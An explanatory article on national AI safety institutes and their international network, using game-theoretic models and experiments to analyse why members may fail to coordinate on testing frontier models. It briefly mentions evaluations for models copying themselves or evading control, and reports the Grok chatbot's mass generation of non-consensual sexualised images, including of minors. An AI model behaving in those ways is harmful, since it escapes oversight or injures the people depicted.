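# Coordination failures within networks of national AI safety bodies

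## National AI safety bodies and their network

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, develops better ways to test them, and advises its government on the results. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. TIME reported a year later that both governments wanted the technical capacity to judge cutting-edge models for themselves. Other countries followed, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union linked their bodies in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. "Institute" remains the common shorthand for all the members' bodies, although some have other titles and the British and American ones have dropped "safety" from their names.

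### What an institute does

Institutes mostly study frontier models, meaning models at or beyond the current state of the art, but this boundary is not precisely defined. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, listed "frontier" among the terms that lacked consensus. EU law uses training compute as a proxy, placing extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train.

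CSIS divides the work of an institute into research, testing and guidance. Governments rarely give one office all three jobs. According to the paper, a government needs its own people for each because AI moves so fast and leaves so many scientific questions open. The jobs also support one another, since research produces test methods, testing shows where those methods fall short, and guidance passes the lessons on to companies and officials.

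An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute test how much a model can help someone mount a cyberattack, how well a developer's safeguards withstand misuse, and how reliably the model behaves as intended. They also look for signs that it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Policymakers receive the results, and the developer uses them to make safety decisions.

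Pre-deployment access is permission for an institute to test a model before its developer releases it, while there is still time to fix a fault or postpone the launch. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, this may be the last chance to do much about a problem, because they are hard to control after release. The governments and companies that discussed testing at Bletchley agreed that it should take place both before and after deployment, according to the chair's record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

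### Why most institutes cannot stop a release

If an institute finds, a week before launch, that a model gives real help to a would-be attacker, in most member countries it can only warn the developer and its own ministers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee also listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in the UK's whole framework, so the institute could not simply refer the matter to a body with more authority.

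Part of the explanation is how governments set these bodies up. They wanted expertise quickly, so they created technical offices and put off legislation, perhaps indefinitely. Congress has still not put the American institute into law. Jurisdiction also matters because, as the committee pointed out, most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. A British or Kenyan prohibition could therefore at most keep a model out of the domestic market.

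A lack of enforcement power may also help a safety body, since companies may be more open with an office that cannot punish them. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, raised the possibility that an office which must both win developers' trust and enforce the law against them will struggle to do both. CFG did not present this as a finding, and in discussing Britain it said that binding rules might equally support the institute's work by stopping companies from backing out of voluntary promises.

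### Four institutes compared

The British institute is the best equipped of those with published budgets. DSIT, the science and technology department to which it belonged, put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The government added £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and holds access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. However, it has no right to that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe an operating model that depends on the companies' goodwill. It may also depend on Washington's. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test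 latest AI models, minister says* (2026) recalled reports that the White House had asked two developers to withhold new models from British testers.

The American institute, by contrast, has little money, but most of the leading Western developers are in its own country. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes this change. By the autumn of 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Officials hired and fired one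 director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. As of November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Its access to developers' models has been better than its funding. By late 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had commitments from all the leading frontier developers to work with the institute on testing, CSIS reported. The center still plays a part in the Trump administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Like the British arrangement, this depends on companies' consent. A bill to write the center into law passed a House committee in June 2026, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. It would raise the center's funding tenfold, to $100 million a year from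 2027 to 2029, but in November its sponsors still hoped to pass it before the new Congress sat in January, according to the Russian daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

The EU AI Office differs from the other bodies because it enforces a law. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, of which the Office is part, can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Office was the only one of the six bodies CFG compared in detail that had regulatory powers. It started with €46.5 million from existing budgets, which is hard to compare with the British body's funding because the Office does much more than test frontier models. Its safety unit still had no head more than 100 days after the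 Office's launch, and CFG concluded that the Office was not really a safety institute and might do better to leave risk assessment to a new body. CFG reached that conclusion in the Office's first months, and gave little weight to its legal powers over developers, which its partners lack.

Singapore's institute is small. The government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre founded in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million). The centre works on testing, safe model design and ways of tracing AI-generated content, and has no regulatory role. Singapore has gained access to models through particular projects. For example, its media and technology authority and the AI Verify Foundation worked with the developer Anthropic on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) across languages and cultures, according to *Safer together*, a 2024 essay by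 The Future Society, a non-profit, for the OECD's AI policy site. Canada is in a similar position, with C$50 million for its institute over five years. Neither sum will pay for a staff as large as Britain's, so the obvious way for institutes of this size to learn about most frontier models is from tests run by others.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The idea of pooling this work dates from the founding of the institutes. At Bletchley, the governments in the testing session said they would plan to develop shared methods and pass evaluation results to other countries where a model would be deployed. For some months they made arrangements in pairs. The United States signed a memorandum with Britain in April 2024 and opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office, while Britain made separate arrangements with Canada and France. This was an inefficient way to connect all ten members, since it would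 have required 45 separate arrangements.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The signatories were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, the same governments that the British chair had listed for the testing session at Bletchley.

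The actual membership was slightly different. The initial members, which the US government announced in September 2024, included Kenya but not Germany or Italy. Those two countries are still represented through the European Union, as is France, which also has its own seat. The ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in December 2025, when Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

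India and Kenya both signed a broader text at the same summit, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), but only Kenya later joined the Network. China's absence matters more than India's. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) remarked on it because China had attended the Bletchley summit, but China had not been in the smaller group on testing from which the Network grew. The Network therefore has no member from one of the two countries where most of the strongest models originate. Chinese developers increasingly release their models with open weights, so those models can spread through member countries whatever the institutes think of them.

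The members met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the copy of their mission statement from Canada's ISED, describes the institutes as "technical organisations". The statement set four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and, as a single priority, information sharing and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development.

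### The problems the Network was to solve

The most obvious problem was duplication. A developer typically releases the same frontier model in many countries, and if ten institutes examine it separately, they repeat much of the same work and the developer has to deal with each of them. In Seoul the signatories said they would coordinate "to maximise efficiency". The American announcement of the San Francisco meeting, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), contained a more direct promise to "minimize duplication of resources". *Safer together* went further and suggested mutual recognition, under which all the institutes would accept a test done by any one of them.

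But institutes can rely on one another's tests only if they know how to read them, and in 2024 methods varied from one institute to the next. The commitment in Seoul to "complementarity and interoperability" was a response to this problem. In practice, it means that a result from Tokyo should be comparable with one from London. CSIS described the alternative as a company having to prove its product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions. The motives were also economic. NIST wrote of avoiding a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation, and CSIS recommended the Network to American readers partly because its practices would mostly affect American companies. Members with no large developers have less reason to care about compliance costs and more to care about seeing the results.

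One institute might still never hear what another had learned. The Seoul signatories wrote that their steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and monitoring harms and incidents. Several of these steps apply only "as appropriate", and the text contains no deadline, common budget or duty to share anything. CSIS noticed the gap before the first meeting and urged the members to settle on goals, deliverables and timelines, warning that collaboration takes significant staff time and possibly money.

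Those burdens fall on particular institutes. One has to draft the common method, another has to lend engineers to a joint test, and a third has to share a finding that its own security services or a developer would prefer to keep quiet. The benefits are largely open to all ten members, including any that contributed nothing. Governments founded the Network because separate national bodies, each acting sensibly on its own, were likely to leave useful common work undone. The Network consists of those same bodies, with the same budgets and the same ministers to answer to, so it may have the same problem.

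## What counts as a coordination failure

Suppose a developer releases a new frontier model that no institute in the Network has tested. This is a coordination failure if each institute was waiting for another to do the work, but not if none of them had access to the model or the right staff, or if they read the developer's own results and saw no need for more testing. These cases look alike from outside.

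A coordination failure occurs when the members of a network decide separately and every member would have preferred another outcome that they could have reached together. The failure is one of inaction when nobody does a task that the members want done, or when somebody does it too late to matter. The better outcome must have been possible with the budgets and legal powers the members had, so a bad result does not qualify merely because richer or wiser governments would have avoided it.

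### Incapacity, disagreement and refusal

If none of the ten members has the laboratory needed to check whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, better coordination would not produce the check, because they lack the money or scientists for it. But members can pool what they have. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes are each too small to cover every frontier model. If they could have tested a model together and neither tested it, their small budgets do not explain why.

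Honest disagreement is not in itself a coordination failure. Two institutes may both know that one attempt in fifty gets past a model's safeguards, yet one may think this tolerable while the other wants the launch postponed. If they then give different advice, each prefers its own advice to a joint statement on the other's terms. Sometimes, though, they disagree because one of them has evidence it hasn't shared. If both would have preferred to decide with the same facts, not sharing that evidence is a coordination failure.

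A member may also prefer the present result. If the White House did ask developers to withhold new models from British testers, as press reports said, the outcome suited one member and hurt another, which makes it a conflict of interest rather than a coordination failure. But there can still be a coordination failure when one member refuses to take part. The others might have been able to offer it something, such as early access to their findings, that would have left everyone better off. Or they might have been able to go ahead without it. If nine of ten institutes could have run a joint test that benefited all nine but didn't, those nine failed to coordinate, regardless of the tenth's position.

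Finding out what governments prefer is the hard part in practice. A communiqué is weak evidence, since a government gives up almost nothing by signing one. Spending money or lending engineers is better evidence. A sincere offer of the form "we will if you will" is better still, because the member making it has said that it would accept the exchange.

### Four games

Game theorists describe these situations with small tables. In the ones below, institute A chooses a row and institute B a column, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are invented for illustration.

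Take a common testing standard. Adopting it means months of rewriting software, and it is worth the trouble only if both institutes adopt it.

| | B adopts | B keeps its own method |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps its own method | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, or outcomes from which neither side gains by moving alone. In one, both institutes adopt the standard, and in the other, both keep their own methods. Both prefer the first. But if A thinks B will adopt with probability p, adopting is worth an average of 4p to A, while keeping its own method is worth a certain 3, so A adopts only if p is above three quarters. Adoption is harder when it depends on more members. If the standard needed all ten members, and each of the other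 nine was independently 95% likely to adopt, the chance that all nine did so would be only 63%, and A would keep its own method. None of the members wants to cheat. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that cooperation in this kind of game is in an actor's own interest once enough others cooperate.

Now suppose there are two candidate standards, one that fits A's existing software and one that fits B's.

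| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's standard | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This game is traditionally called the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. It is a distributional conflict because both players prefer either agreement to none but disagree about which is better. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each insists on its own standard 60% of the time. They then fail to match 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either could have had by accepting the other's standard. This sort of stalemate is a coordination failure, but an agreement on A's standard is not, even if B complains about it for years, because any change that pleased B would hurt A.

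Shared research raises a different problem. Suppose two institutes can each spend 3 on a study that gives each of them a benefit of 2.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not pay | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it keeps its money, and the same is true for B. Both therefore keep their money and end with nothing, when they could have had 1 each by contributing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of free riding. Assuring each institute that the other will contribute would solve the stag hunt, but it doesn't help here, because each still gains by withholding its own contribution.

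The last table concerns a job that somebody needs to do once, such as testing a model in the week before its launch. The result is worth 10 to each institute, and any institute that runs the test gives up 3.

| | B tests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 7, 7 | 7, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced this game in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, according to *Let George Do It*, a paper on group size and free riding. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, A would run the test if it knew that B would not, but A has to guess. If both wait in the hope of 10, both get nothing. If both test, they duplicate work, which the Network's founders promised to reduce. This duplication counts as a coordination failure only if they could have split the cost of a single test and ended up with 8.5 each.

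### Best shots, weakest links and sums

How badly a group does also depends on how its members' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared three rules for how contributions determine the amount of a public good that everyone gets. Under the summation rule, which economists had usually assumed, contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Hirshleifer showed that groups underprovide the good by much less under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, and by more under the best-shot rule.

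When the weakest effort sets the result, the member making it cannot free ride on the others, because doing less lowers the benefit it receives itself. When only the best effort counts, every other effort is wasted, so each member has a good reason to leave the work to another. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules with players who contributed in sequence. As predicted, free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

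Testing a particular model is close to a best-shot task. One careful evaluation gives all ten members most of the information they need, provided the institute that ran it shares the result, and a second, weaker one adds little. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) uses the usual distinction between a public good, which nobody can keep others from using, and a club good, which its owner can restrict although sharing it uses nothing up. An unpublished test result is a club good, so the Network needs the same member to do the work and share the result.

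A common standard is closer to a weakest-link problem. If a developer wants to prove its model safe once for all ten jurisdictions, a single hold-out means a second round of tests. The comparison is not exact, because a method shared by nine institutes is still useful. But any one institute can prevent the full result, which makes free riding less tempting and mutual confidence more important.

When a model causes harm in several countries, understanding the incident depends on the sum of each institute's reports and technical findings, and each institute can hope that the others will supply enough. Containing the harm may then depend on the weakest link, if the service can keep running from whichever country is most permissive. A network could therefore do well at investigating an incident and badly at containing it.

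By this reasoning, testing, the institutes' main work, is the task most exposed to free riding. An important exception is the "privileged group", an idea that Blomquist and colleagues borrow from the economist Mancur Olson. Members of such a group gain enough from a good to supply it whatever the others do. Britain's institute looks like such a member, because its government pays for tests that it wants for its own purposes, and the other nine institutes can benefit at no extra cost to Britain. But Britain chooses the tests. Checking how a model's safeguards hold up in Swahili matters more to Kenya than to Britain, and this argument gives no reason to expect Britain to do it. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers deciding alone may start racing each other and so reduce the benefit.

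### Ten members and one volunteer

In a volunteer's dilemma between two institutes, each must guess what the other will do. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) sets out the game for n members, which covers a network of ten. Each member decides whether to run the test, at the same time as the others and without consulting them. If at least one runs it, all receive b, and each member that runs it loses c, which is less than b. If nobody runs it, all receive nothing.

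There are n equilibria in which exactly one member acts, and any of them would be efficient. But identical members have no way of telling which of them it should be. The remaining possibility is that all behave alike and each abstains with some probability q. Acting brings b − c for certain. Abstaining brings b unless the other n − 1 members abstain as well, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one:

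b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

It follows that q^(n−1) = c/b, and so each member abstains with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that all n abstain is q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

For a test that costs 30% of what it is worth to each member, the formulas give these figures.

| Members | Each abstains | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
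| 3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

So enlarging the group makes it more likely that nobody acts, and this probability approaches c/b, here 0.3. Each member becomes less likely to act as the group grows, and the extra members don't quite make up for it. Cost has a stronger effect. If the test cost 80% of its worth, ten members would leave it undone 78% of the time. The last column shows that, when c/b is 0.3, ten members neglect a quarter of their tasks and duplicate more than a third, so evidence of duplicated work does not show that a network is free of inaction.

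Olson claimed in 1965 that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good. The volunteer's dilemma gives that claim a precise form. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested it in the laboratory, with people in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 playing for 20 rounds. A player received 1 if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, so the ratio of the cost to the 0.8 at stake was 0.25. *Application*, a chapter that re-analyses their data, gives volunteer rates from a fitted model. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the two volunteer rates.

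| Group size | Volunteer rate in theory | Volunteer rate, fitted to the data | Nobody acts, in theory | Nobody acts, at the fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Goeree and colleagues found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, while the theory predicts they become more common. They explain this by imperfect calculation. People choose the better option more often than the worse one, but with some noise, which pulls every rate towards one half. Where the theory predicts that 12% will volunteer, noise adds volunteers, and with twelve players a few extra are enough to make it rarer that nobody volunteers.

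Kopányi-Peuker's own experiment gave a similar result with much larger groups. She had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, with a benefit of €10 and a volunteering cost of €5 or €8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

The 26% figure for ten members is therefore probably too pessimistic as a forecast, but this is little reassurance. Students volunteer on impulse, while a government office that needs a budget line and a minister's approval is less likely to evaluate a model by mistake. The right value of n is also uncertain. If only three of the ten institutes have the access and staff to test a given model, n is three, and groups of that size did badly in Amsterdam and Valencia.

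Institutes can also talk to one another and watch what the others do, which the basic game does not allow. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Kopányi-Peuker summarises, groups of three had two minutes in which any one player could step forward. Someone did in about 84% of the groups, but in around two thirds of those it happened in the last moments. That may be too late for a test that has to precede a launch. The obvious remedy is to name the volunteer in advance, though somebody then has to pay for the arrangement used to choose one.

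### When nobody knows how much is enough

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that everyone knows one test is enough, but institutes seldom know this. It is still unclear how much testing a model needs before release and at what level of capability it becomes dangerous. Two experiments suggest that this kind of uncertainty can damage coordination more than uncertainty about how bad the harm would be.

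In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment with 400 students at Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg had climate policy in mind but did not tell the players. They think the results apply equally to other dangerous thresholds, such as the level of antibiotic use at which a disease becomes resistant.

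If ten players must supply 150 chips to avoid a catastrophe, an equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A player who expects the other nine to supply 135 is better off spending that €6 to avoid a loss of €15, so the game is a stag hunt. In another version, the players knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. One more €1 chip then cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and returns another €0.05, so the buyer gets back only €0.20. The group as a whole gets €2. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the group benefits from each €1 chip, but the player who buys it loses money.

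| What the players knew | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but coordination failed when the threshold was uncertain, even though each player would have been €14 better off if the group had contributed 200 chips than if it had contributed none. This failure fully meets the definition. That is easier to establish in a laboratory because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

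When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher group targets than when it was known, 166 chips on average against about 150, but contributed half as much. With a known threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged. In that version, 30% of players gave nothing and 36% gave only their ten cheap chips. Institutes could do likewise by sending someone to every workshop but not taking part in the expensive joint test.

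By the arithmetic above, a €1 chip is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the uncertain range is at least €0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate by comparing five ranges, with ten groups of ten students for each.

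| Range of the threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups kept at least a 30% chance of safety. When the range was ten chips wider, no group escaped. So a modest improvement in knowledge may change a great deal, but only if it makes the range narrow enough.

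For AI, this would favour spending on measuring dangerous capabilities, since agreement on where danger begins gives each government a selfish reason to do its part. The analogy is limited because AI may have no single threshold, and governments meet year after year, while these students played only once, for real money. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also notes that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. A rough red line may therefore be worth drawing even if the institutes cannot agree on its exact position.

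### The Grok images

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the players their payoffs. In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including minors. Just Security's commentary *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists the responses. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that hosts the chatbot. India demanded compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, and the European Commission ordered it to preserve its documents. xAI then blocked the images in the countries where they were illegal.

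Just Security treats the episode as a plain failure of coordination, in which governments were willing to act but lacked the channels to do so together. The governments certainly made their decisions separately, but it is unclear what better outcome they could have reached. The commentary proposes that institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. They could have done this with little effort, but it would probably have changed little, because the abuse was public and the major jurisdictions reacted within days anyway.

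A more serious alternative would have been a joint demand that xAI switch the function off everywhere, with one deadline and penalties in each country. A company that does only the minimum each country requires has fewer options when many countries set the same minimum. The governments that acted could have agreed on such a demand under their existing laws. They could not have forced xAI to comply in countries that stayed out, including xAI's own, so the demand's success would have depended on how much the company feared losing the other markets.

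Whether every government preferred that outcome depends on the type of image. Child sexual abuse material is not protected expression anywhere, as Just Security points out, and it is hard to think of a government that would have objected to a worldwide block on it. The case for a coordination failure is therefore good for that material but weaker for images of adults. Just Security acknowledges that free-speech protections make content regulation difficult in the United States, and the Americans it names as acting against the images are senators and California's attorney general, who do not speak for the federal government. The governments that acted may also have wanted different remedies. Indonesia banned the whole product, while the European Commission asked for documents to be kept, and some of that difference may have been honest disagreement about what the law or the harm required.

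Little of this can count against the Network, because Malaysia, Indonesia, India and Brazil do not belong to it, and the bodies that acted were mainly regulators, prosecutors and legislators, with powers that most institutes lack. But an institute could have checked whether determined users could get around xAI's country-by-country block, and told the others. That was an ordinary best-shot task, useful to every member and small enough for one of them to do alone.

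## Whether a network can repeat the problem it was founded to solve

If each of ten institutes hopes that another will test a new model, they could agree to take turns. But someone has to draft the rota, persuade the others to accept it and chase those that miss their turn. All ten would benefit from the rota whoever did this work, so an institute that was waiting for someone else to run the tests has the same reason to wait for someone else to organise the rota.

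Bates (1988), in *Contra Contractarianism*, raised this difficulty against theories that explain institutions by the benefits they bring. His argument has four steps:

1. When members of a group decide separately, they provide too little of a good that they all share.
2. An institution, such as a common rule or a coordinating office, could correct this.
3. The institution is itself a shared good, because members benefit from it whether or not they helped to build it.
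4. Members will therefore provide too little of the institution as well.

The second-order problem is that a network can face the same problem it was founded to solve. Bates wrote that such an institution is "subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve", even if it would make every member equally better off. If some members would gain more than others, members also have to agree on which version of the institution to build, and each will hold out for the version that suits it.

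*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), a study of how people manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, argues that firms and states have a way around this. The owner of a firm keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else, and a ruler keeps part of what the subjects produce. Both therefore have a selfish reason to organise people, watch them and punish those who shirk. Nobody in a network of equals has a similar claim to the gains. If the Network saved its members £50 million of duplicated testing, the institute that coordinated the work would receive no special share of the saving.

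Ostrom divided the problem facing a group of equals into three parts: who supplies the rules, why anyone should believe a promise to follow them, and who checks. In her account of promises, a member keeps a rule if C > B − S, where C is what it gains by complying, B is what it gains by breaking the rule, and S is the punishment it expects. An institute may promise engineers for a joint test in March, but its minister may then want them for other work that month. If keeping the promise is worth 2 to the institute and breaking it is worth 5, the expected punishment must be greater than 3 for the institute to keep its promise. The Seoul statement created no duties, so it could hardly provide for punishments.

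Bates thought it obvious that some people do manage to build institutions, and found this puzzling. Ostrom noticed that he had presumed the second-order problem to be no easier than the original one, which the first three steps do not guarantee. Organising can be much cheaper than the work it organises. If drafting a rota costs one institute 1, and the rota makes each of the ten better off by 2, any of them would gain by drafting it alone, although none would pay for all the tests. They still have to find a volunteer, but this is a milder problem than the one they began with. Organising also does not always require an organisation. In Ostrom's account, it mainly means replacing simultaneous decisions with a sequence in which each can depend on the last. An institute does some of this when it emails the other nine to announce that it has started testing a model.

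### When organising is easier than the work itself

The argument is weakest when one member gains enough from the institution to pay for it alone, as in Olson's privileged group. A coordinating office may cost only a few salaries, and a government that wants its own test methods to become the common ones might gladly pay them. The same reasoning applies to meetings and to tests that a rich member wants for itself, but not to work that might embarrass the paying government's own developers. The other members also depend on that government staying interested.

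Protecting the ozone layer is a global example of this. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) argued that every industrial country gained so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that it would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased the chemicals out, governments still had to make the ban attractive to poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Containing a harmful AI service could run into the same obstacles.

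The Network also has the advantage of already existing. Keohane's *After Hegemony* argues that international regimes, the rules and bodies through which states manage an issue, are easier to maintain than to create, so a regime can survive in conditions too unfavourable to have produced it. One plausible reason is that members have already negotiated who belongs and learned whom to call, and would have to do both again if they started afresh. This helps most with things that last once made, such as a secure channel, an agreed vocabulary or a library of test code. It helps less with testing, because each new model needs new work. A network that takes little to run can also survive while idle, so the Network's survival is weak evidence that its members are doing anything together.

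Repeated dealings give members another reason to contribute. Institutes meet year after year, so each can make its help conditional on what the others did last time. Bates himself looked to repeated dealings for an answer. When players are unsure of one another's motives, signaling a willingness to cooperate can be worthwhile in the hope that others will reciprocate, and he thought trust and a sense of community could grow this way.

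Conditional cooperation needs contributions that others can see. If an institute fails to send the engineers it promised, its partners will notice, but they may never learn that it withheld an alarming result. Conditional cooperation also needs members who are willing to wait for a return. Ostrom contrasts village fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters, with the crews of large trawlers, who can move on when the fish run out. The American center lost two directors in 2026 and still has no basis in law, so its staff may find it hard to give something up this year in return for a favour in three years.

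Some common rules hold even if members are impatient and nobody punishes violations. Once all ten institutes use the same format for reporting test results, none of them gains by switching to another. The same is true of definitions and the scales for grading a model's capabilities. The second-order problem then arises mostly in choosing the rule, where conflict over who benefits most can still cause delay.

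According to *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, identical members need no agreement to provide weakest-link goods, but unequal members do, and their agreement fails unless some of them compensate others. Caparros and Finus (2016) count measures against money laundering and minimum standards in marine law among these goods. If the smallest institute cannot afford to convert its software to a common testing standard, a larger one may have to pay for the conversion, and the larger institutes could then argue about which of them should pay.

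### An agreement among ten institutes

Much of the institutes' work takes more resources than drafting a format, and no outside authority can make them do it. Barrett's model predicts how many members will take on such work by agreement. In the following version, which uses numbers chosen for the Network, each of ten institutes decides whether to act, for example by running one large evaluation a year on a model that nobody else is testing and publishing the result. An institute loses 3.5 units by acting, and each act gives 1 unit to every member, including the institute that acts.

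An institute deciding alone would spend 3.5 to gain 1 from its own action, so it does nothing, regardless of what it expects the others to do. If all ten acted, each would receive 10, for a net gain of 6.5.

The institutes can now make an agreement. First, each chooses whether to sign. The signatories then decide jointly whether to act, choosing whatever is best for them as a group. Finally, those that did not sign decide separately, and they never act. Barrett assumes that signatories always do what they have agreed. All ten institutes already belong to the Network, but only the signatories take on the costly task.

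If k signatories act, each ends up with k − 3.5. This is positive for four or more signatories but negative for three or fewer, so a group of three would sensibly agree to do nothing.

| Signatories | Do they act? | Each signatory nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | Yes | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
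| 10 | Yes | 6.5 | – | 65 |

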